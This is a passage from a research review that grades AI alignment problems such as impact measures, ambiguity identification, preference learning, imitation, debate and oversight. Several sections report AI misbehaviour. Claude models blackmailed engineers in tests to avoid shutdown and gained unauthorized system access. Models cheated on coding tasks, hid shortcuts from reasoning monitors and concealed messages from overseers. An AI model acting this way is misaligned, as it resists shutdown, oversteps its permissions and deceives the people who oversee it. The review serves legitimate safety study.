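Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the effect of the penalty depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If extreme errors are rare enough (a *light tail*) and independent of true value, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value. If they are more common (a *heavy tail*), a policy can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

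For example, suppose the chance that the starting model's output has an error above *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above a million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$. A model that makes such errors once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1,000 in average reward with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the average error by 1,000 would require a divergence of about 993 nats. Kwa and colleagues tested some existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but future sources of reward might differ.

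### Grades

**Domesticity is open.** Soares and Fallenstein wanted a safe way to give an intelligent agent an incentive to have little impact. Attainable utility preservation gives simple agents this incentive by penalizing impact, but an intelligent agent could use subagents to avoid the penalty.

**Impact measures are also open.** The tests show that a general penalty can reduce side effects without preventing useful work. But every known baseline has serious problems, and no measure reliably separates the family's new life from damage to the neighbors' houses. The grade "abandoned" would be wrong because work continued in 2026, but that work limits the rate of bad outcomes more than the total amount of change. If other researchers do the same, "reformulated" may become the better grade.

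**Mild optimization is partly solved.** Quantilizers limit harm without anyone having to specify what counts as harm, and language models now provide usable base distributions for many tasks. This approach doesn't extend to tasks that the base model almost never completes, which is where a far more capable system would be most useful. The divergence penalties that developers use in training are practical but don't have the quantilizer's guarantee on harm.

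## Ambiguity identification and conservative concepts in machine learning

Low-impact agents and quantilizers still need a goal. A system that learns its goal from examples can learn the wrong one, because the examples may fit several goals. The entries on **ambiguity identification** (2014) and **inductive ambiguity identification** (2016) are about noticing when they do. The 2016 entry on **conservative concepts** is about learning a concept that excludes highly unusual cases.

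Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story they call a classic parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well with little training data. All the photos of Soviet tanks come from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network is sorting them by brightness. Taylor and colleagues cite only a 1992 retelling, so the story is better read as an illustration than as an experiment. But the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made.

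Soares and Fallenstein worried that a system could make the same mistake when learning human values. If people label many scenes of happy humans as good, the simplest rule that fits the labels may be that human-shaped things should look happy. A system with this goal might build smiling animatronic figures.

The system must both notice when its data leave a question undecided and ask people only when necessary. A tank classifier that asked about every photo would never make a mistake, but it would be useless. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that some ambiguities matter more than others. People care whether the human-shaped things are human, but probably not whether there is a breeze.

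### A learner that can answer "I don't know"

In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh described the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework. A KWIK learner keeps a list of rules that fit the data so far. If all the rules give the same label for a new case, the learner outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person can supply the label.

Suppose eight rules fit the tank photos and every label is correct. The true rule goes by the tank's shape, and the other seven go by brightness, mud, trees and so on. The next photo is of an American tank on a sunny day. The brightness rule classifies it as Soviet and the shape rule classifies it as American, so the learner answers "I don't know". A person labels it American, and the learner rules out the brightness rule and any others that got it wrong.

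Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one of the seven wrong rules, so the learner gives this response at most seven times. It never makes a mistake, because the true rule always stays on the list and the learner gives a definite answer only when all the remaining rules agree.

Taylor and colleagues had guarantees like this in mind when they set their standard: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." But the example depends on assumptions that fail for neural networks:

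| Assumption | Problem for a neural network |
|---|---|
| There are few rules. | A network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so a limit of one question per wrong setting is no help. |
| The rules that fit the data usually agree on new cases. | A large network can often fit the same data in ways that disagree about almost any new case, so the learner would keep asking. |
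| The true rule is on the list. | What people want may not match any setting of the network, and the remaining settings could all agree on a wrong answer. |
| The labels are correct. | One wrong label eliminates the true rule. |

In 2016, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple classes of rules, such as small finite sets. A 2011 version relaxed the third assumption (realizability), but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

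### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A system could instead flag inputs that don't look like its training data. This is useful, but it can flag unfamiliar inputs that aren't ambiguous and may miss ambiguous ones that look familiar. For example, the American tank and the sunny day are each familiar, and only their combination is new.

**Conformal prediction** gives each case a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. For an ambiguous photo, the set might be "Soviet or American". The guarantee assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, which would no longer be true if the Soviets began disguising their tanks in response to the classifier. Even when the guarantee holds, the set omits the right label in about 50 of every 1,000 cases, so the method falls far short of zero significant mistakes.

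Language models can also decline to answer, but whether they do depends partly on how developers score them. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and confidence can be badly wrong on cases that the training data covers poorly.

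### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that trained agents can learn the wrong goal, much as the tank classifier learned the wrong concept. The paper defines **goal misgeneralization** as an agent staying competent in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent had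 no way to ask the researchers which one did.

More varied training can reduce misgeneralization, which fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew which feature to vary, while the entries are about finding that feature when nobody has thought of it.

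### Training several answers to the same data

Some methods look for such features by training several models that all fit the data but differ in their predictions elsewhere. One such method, DivDis, gives a network several output heads and penalizes them for making related predictions on new, unlabelled examples. With the tank photos, one head might learn shape and another brightness.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this idea to the coin problem with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any rewards, and produced two guesses about its goal, which amounted to "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person could look at one picture for each guess and choose between them. The agent then trained further on the chosen goal.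 The researchers tested each version on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both guesses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

This is close to what the entries describe, because the system found the neglected feature and asked a single question about it. But it had to see the new levels first, and the choice was between only two goals in a simple game. In a harder case, the right goal might not be among the guesses. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't report a score for an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures came from a wrong goal rather than poor play.

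### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an ideal agent that is careful about everything its experience leaves open. It takes its most probable models of the world until together they cover more than a set share of its beliefs, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. (Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, but over sets of probabilities.)

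For example, suppose the agent gives four models probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The first three add up to 98%, so the agent ignores the fourth. A novel plan is worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0.1 in the third, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 in the first two and 0.5 in the third. The agent prefers the familiar plan because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the novel plan.

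Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It is more likely to do this when it estimates that the mentor could get much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time, and that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor.

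They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. The designers can make this probability as close to 1 as they like without knowing how to define the event, as long as they set an upper limit on the computation needed to recognize it.

This result comes closest to the agenda's standard, since it covers the agent's whole lifetime and the agent's rate of asking questions falls toward zero. But it doesn't rule out harmful events that have happened before, including any that the mentor caused. It also requires the true model of the world to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent's calculations are intractable in general.

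Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, wanted a check that could block another system's dangerous actions. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is right. The most frightened member's estimate of the risk is always at least as high as the true risk, but following it would block almost everything. They therefore also take into account how plausible each theory is. The check multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product:

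| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Theory B has the highest product, so the estimated risk is 30%. The weighted average of the three predictions is 12.7%. The 30% estimate is a safe upper limit if A or B is true, but far too low if C is true.

This problem is guaranteed to go away eventually if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. If another theory then has a higher product, it must predict a higher chance of harm, so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. However, the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an agent whose actions change what it sees next doesn't get independent draws. Bengio and colleagues also have results for that case,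 but they leave open how to produce data about harm.

### The average screwdriver

To illustrate conservative concepts, Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might also accept an extremely small screwdriver, which would be cheaper to make. But a concept that included only exact copies of the 10,000 examples would be too narrow, because the system couldn't make anything.

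Training a classifier and then building whatever it rates most highly tends to fail, because searching for a high score often finds objects that the classifier rates highly by mistake. People can label those mistakes and retrain it, but the new classifier usually makes others. A second network could check that each new object is indistinguishable from the training examples, but this may be too strict. If the examples are screwdrivers and the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on their handles, the second network could reject every screwdriver it makes.

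Taylor and colleagues also suggest counting something as a screwdriver only if it is unambiguously one. A KWIK learner could do this by accepting only objects that every remaining rule classifies as screwdrivers. This might produce a good concept if the list of rules is short and sensible, but if it includes every rule that a large network can represent, their classifications may match on little beyond the original 10,000 examples, and the concept would again be too narrow. Conservative concepts therefore need much the same thing that ambiguity identification still lacks, a way to decide which rules to take seriously.

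### How alignment training generalizes

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale, because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training in avoiding harm had consisted of chats, without the tools that an AI agent uses. The paper concluded that this training mostly didn't specify how to behave as an agent, and that the models fell back on patterns from earlier training, probably including science fiction about AI.

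They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of tempting scenario. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word.)

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude resists them and explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
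| Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests much less than the other data did, yet the model trained on it also did best overall on a separate, broader audit. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores, but much of the improvement didn't carry over beyond the tests. This suggests that training on reasons can guide a model in more new cases than training on examples of good behaviour can. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

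Other work from 2026 shows how much the training data can leave undecided. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from the training data often didn't remove the trait from the model. They still don't know which of the remaining examples pass it on.

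The evidence is more encouraging for problems that people have already identified. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods to mitigate ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the study covered only problems that already had a public benchmark.

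In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. He wrote in December that it often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That could make it harder to notice when a model is guessing what people want.

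Current systems don't meet the standard of zero significant mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, and a configuration error had given them internet access. But Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Even a perfect test score wouldn't prove that a system met the standard. A model that fails in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests.

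### Grades

**Ambiguity identification is partly solved.** Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find the dimensions that a data set doesn't cover. Ideal agents such as Cohen and Hutter's can take account of what their data leave open and ask for help less and less often. Nobody could run these agents, but the 2014 agenda allowed such solutions. However, the agents only respond to uncertainty about particular plans. They don't identify these dimensions or write questions about them, and they need the true model to be among their hypotheses.

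**Inductive ambiguity identification is still an open problem.** The 2016 agenda called for a method that works for capable systems in practice. ACE detected an ambiguity and asked one useful question, but only in a simple game. No known method reliably does both for large neural networks, and today's language models can act on a wrong guess without asking.

The problem of conservative concepts has been **reformulated**. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier whose concepts exclude edge cases, but the most relevant later work is about which actions a cautious agent should take or block. That work may matter more for safety, but it doesn't give a classifier a concept of, for example, a normal screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative concepts" are a natural category, but they didn't argue that they aren't, so this entry isn't marked "disputed as ill-posed".

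## Learning from people: preferences, imitation and oversight

A system that notices a gap in its training data can ask a person to fill it. But people make mistakes, and what they say or do doesn't always reflect what they want. **Operator modeling** (2014) is about working out what a system's operators want, **robust human imitation** (2016) is about getting a system to act as people would, and **informed oversight** (2016) is about helping people judge the system's work.

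### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to be able to extract an operator's preferences from a model of that operator, even if the model became arbitrarily accurate and represented the operator as part of the wider world. They thought **inverse reinforcement learning** was a good start. In this method, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program uses a person's actions to search for the reward function that the person is maximizing.

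People don't always choose what is best for them, so many versions of the method allow for random errors. They assume that someone chooses action *a* with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

where *R* is the reward and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 2 and coffee is worth 1 more than tea, the person chooses coffee about 88% of the time. But if β is 1, the same choices would mean that coffee is worth 2 more, so the program needs some idea of how careful the person is.

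This allows for slips but not for systematic errors. If someone wants to quit smoking but lights a cigarette every morning, the program will conclude that they value the cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For example, there are two ways to explain why someone eats cake every day:

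- They want cake, and they always choose the best option.
- They want to avoid cake, and they always choose the worst option.

More observations won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

Preferring simpler explanations, the usual way to rule out strange ones, does not rule out the second explanation, which is the first with two minus signs added and so almost as simple. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. A true account of human preferences would have to include all our biases, so it would probably be more complicated than the habit explanation.

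Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program can already predict the person perfectly, so their result bears directly on the second demand. It shows that a more accurate model doesn't by itself reveal what the person wants. Designers must also supply assumptions about what counts as a mistake. This may be possible, since people often agree on when someone is being irrational.

### Assistance games

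Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the problem as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an **assistance game**. Both get the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and $\theta$, which describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot's goal is always to help the person, so it can learn that someone wants coffee without wanting coffee for itself.

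In their example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot infers | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | Staples are worth more | 90 staples | 45.9 |
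| One of each | 1.00 | They are worth about the same | 50 of each | 50 |

A person working alone would make two staples, but one who knows the robot is watching should give up 0.02 in value to teach it something worth 4.1. A robot that assumed the person was ignoring it would misread this teaching.

These games are hard to solve because the robot must plan without being sure of its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot only needs to keep track of the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then reduced the computation by an exponential factor, with a method that doesn't require the person to be rational.

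Even so, earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to a version of the video game Minecraft with over $10^{400}$. The assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly, because most early guesses were wrong and cost reward, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The new method trains a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to plan. The researchers tested it with a simulated person:

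| Builder | House completed | Person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best ordinary assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

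This is progress on acting under uncertainty about someone's goal. But the designers supplied a collection of typical houses and a model of how people build them, and that model is the planner, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The person in the game is also a separate player with a fixed goal, whereas an actual operator is part of the world, and the system might change what they want.

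### Ratings and written principles

Developers of language models mostly took a different route. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, using the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the model's scores for the two clips. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written down a reward for backflips. OpenAI later trained language models in the same way on comparisons between answers. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human comparisons with a list of written principles. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles, and a model also chose the better answer in each pair.

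This formula is the earlier one with two options and β set to 1, so it also treats people's errors as random. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training on ratings of single answers discourages a system from asking what the user meant. Written principles avoid some of the raters' mistakes, but someone has to write them and a model has to interpret them. Neither method extracts preferences from a model of the operator.

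### Imitation and compounding errors

A system could do what a trusted person would do after some thought, without having to work out what people want. Taylor and colleagues wanted an objective that gives a system a higher score for closer imitation. They considered a system that answers questions after seeing many answers from one person, and asked for a statistical guarantee that its answers would eventually be reliably good.

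One suggestion was to train the system to produce answers that a second system can't distinguish from the person's. This fails if the second system can assess grammar but not content, because the first then learns only to write grammatical nonsense.

A simpler method succeeded. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of human text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person wrote. Better imitation lowers this loss. If people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 90% has a loss of 0.76.

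An imitator with a low average loss can still behave badly over a long task, because its mistakes can take it into situations that its teacher never faced. Suppose an imitation driver has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and has never seen anyone drive back onto it. Over 100 steps, it spends up to 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5 steps off the road on average. If it always recovered at once, it would average 0.1 steps. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved more generally that an imitator with an error rate of ε in the teacher's situations can have a total error that grows as $T^2\varepsilon$ over *T* steps. They also gave a training method that reduces this to $T\varepsilon$ where recovery is possible.

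*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the logarithmic loss helps here too. For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, it proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2 \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *D* is a distance between the imitator's whole runs and the teacher's, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. For the network with $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings that caused trouble for KWIK learners, about 2.2 billion demonstrations would bring the bound down to 0.01. That is a lot, but far fewer than one question per wrong setting. The result still assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the demonstrations, and people are rarely that consistent.

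### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped the assumption that the learner can start again after each attempt. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of its teacher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the teacher to act.

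Suppose one model predicts that the teacher turns left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.3, and asks with 0.2. As it learns, the models agree more and it asks less. Cohen and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \leq |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

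where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step *t*, |𝒜| is the number of actions, *w* is the starting weight of the true model, and α sets how implausible a model must be before the imitator ignores it. The imitator always keeps the true model in its set with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. They also proved that events that are extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge.

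These are the kind of guarantees the 2016 agenda aimed for, but the bounds are very weak. With two actions, a *w* of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, the first bound allows about four trillion steps at which the imitator is more likely than not to ask. With the same values, the bound on unlikely events is uninformative, even for a single step, unless the teacher's probability of causing the event is below roughly $10^{-3456}$.

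The method can do much better in practice. In a simulation, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the agent. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. But the true model was among those it started with, as the theorems also require. Cohen and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic for real teachers.

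### Beyond imitation

Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would be enough for tasks such as designing a new jet engine. Imitating an engineer might require a detailed psychological model of one, and that could be harder than learning engineering. Developers have since acted on much the same view by starting with a model that imitates human text, then using reinforcement learning to reward it for results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human examples of how to reason.

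Rewarding a model for correct answers gives up much of the original safety argument for imitation, which was that an accurate imitator of a trusted person should do nothing much worse than that person would do. The rewarded model may find methods that no person would use, including cheating. People then have to judge its work, which is the problem of informed oversight.

### The plagiarized novel

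Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels and gets a reward when a person likes them. It might copy an existing novel and change the wording enough to defeat a text search. A reader could spot the copying by comparing the two books, but wouldn't know which existing book to check. Because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect, the person may miss it even if they are much more intelligent than the system.

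In a second example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least important bits of each image. Those bits should look random, and so do encrypted messages, so an overseer without the key can't tell the difference, however clever it is.

Christiano suggested in 2016 that a system should produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. A system that writes a novel, for example, might list the books it drew on. The system needs a separate incentive to make the report informative, even when this lowers the score for the action. If a novel that looks original scores 9 and one that the report reveals as a copy scores 2, a system that only maximizes its score will leave the source off the list.

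The overseer could carefully check a random 5% of the novels. A penalty of more than 7/0.05 = 140 for an undisclosed source would then make disclosing sources better than hiding them. But this works only if a careful check would find the copying. It would not work for the cat pictures, because no check would reveal the messages in them. Taylor and colleagues also didn't know what form reports should take in general. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages or other kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought of.

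In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found evidence that this problem affects language models. They asked people with limited time to check a model's answers. Training the model on human ratings didn't make it more accurate at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming.

### AI help for the overseer

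In 2018 DeepMind researchers including Jan Leike, who had also worked on the grain-of-truth problem, proposed **recursive reward modeling**. People first train AI assistants on tasks that are easy to judge, then use those assistants to judge harder tasks. To evaluate a novel, for example, one assistant could summarize the plot and another could check the prose. An assistant that searched for similar books would directly address the plagiarism example.

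OpenAI tested a related idea on book summaries in 2021. A model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries were sensible, but they were as good as human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

Models that criticize other models' work have done better. In a 2022 OpenAI study, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in computer code. For errors that occurred naturally in a language model's code, judges preferred the trained model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. However, the trained model also invented some problems. These criticisms are close to the reports that Christiano had in mind, but the 2022 study found signs that models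 could recognize flaws that they didn't put into words.

### Debate

A critic can also be wrong or dishonest, so one might train a second model to answer it. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed **debate** in 2018. In this method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

Complexity theory gives this hope some support. Suppose the judge can only do polynomial-time calculations. A single system that presents a proof can convince the judge of answers to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Two ideal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes the question of who wins in many kinds of game. The judge only has to check the final position, not every line of play, because each debater picks the moves that are worst for the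 other.

In the first experiment, two programs argued about which digit was in an image. They took turns revealing pixels to a simple classifier that acted as the judge. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in a debate, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models in 2024. The debaters could read a long story and quote from it, but the judges couldn't see the story.

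| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

These gains are large, but the debaters could quote from a text that the judges did not have. In a broader study that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found mixed results when the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters. That case is closer to a person overseeing a more capable system.

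Debate has a serious theoretical problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can give an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and checking one step at random finds it only 1% of the time.

**Prover-estimator debate**, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, is designed to deal with it:

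1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability should be higher or lower.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can check.

The estimator can now give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have a probability of only 37%, so the estimator can give the conclusion a low probability without finding the mistake. The prover can't identify the false step either, so it can't gain by challenging these estimates.

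Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent needs. The proof requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument isn't stable, since raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the overall estimate from 37% to 90%. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

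### Weak supervisors and strong students

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 what happens if the supervisor gets no help. They had small language models label data, trained much larger models on those labels, and measured

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 84%, and the same student scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered 80% of the gap between 60% and 90%. In the study, students usually did better than their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, a method that reinforced the student's own confident answers recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% on predicting which chat answers people prefer.

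The results are probably good because the large model can already do the task, and the labels mostly specify which task to do. But a small model's mistakes differ from a person's. A very capable student may easily predict human mistakes and learn to repeat them, like the human simulator in the work on eliciting latent knowledge. The experiments also provide little evidence about a student that tries to mislead its supervisor.

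### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can serve as a report. In a 2025 OpenAI study, a model in training learned to cheat on programming tasks. A weaker model that read its reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

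It is tempting to penalize a model whenever it writes about cheating, but the model may simply stop mentioning it. Google examined a small run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
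| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who only read the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure, the amount of discussion stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. The result comes from one small run, and the model wasn't one Google released, but the 2025 OpenAI study found the same effect.

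Avoiding such pressure may not be enough. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. Models may also do more of their reasoning without words. According to a news report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

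### Grades

**Operator modeling is open.** Assistance games show how a system could act on uncertain beliefs about someone's preferences, but designers have to specify how preferences relate to behaviour, and no method treats the operator as part of the world. Developers have shifted to ratings and principles, which could justify the label "reformulated", but some researchers still work on the original question. The entry isn't marked "disputed as ill-posed" because Armstrong and Mindermann rule out only methods that make no assumptions about how people make mistakes.

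**Robust human imitation is partly solved.** Training a model to predict text with a logarithmic loss rewards better imitation, and it works for a very wide range of human writing. But there is still no adequate guarantee that the model will imitate well. The theorems assume that the true teacher is among the learner's hypotheses, and the ones that cover a single unbroken lifetime are too weak to be useful. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide the guarantee, since it makes models more capable by moving them away from imitation.

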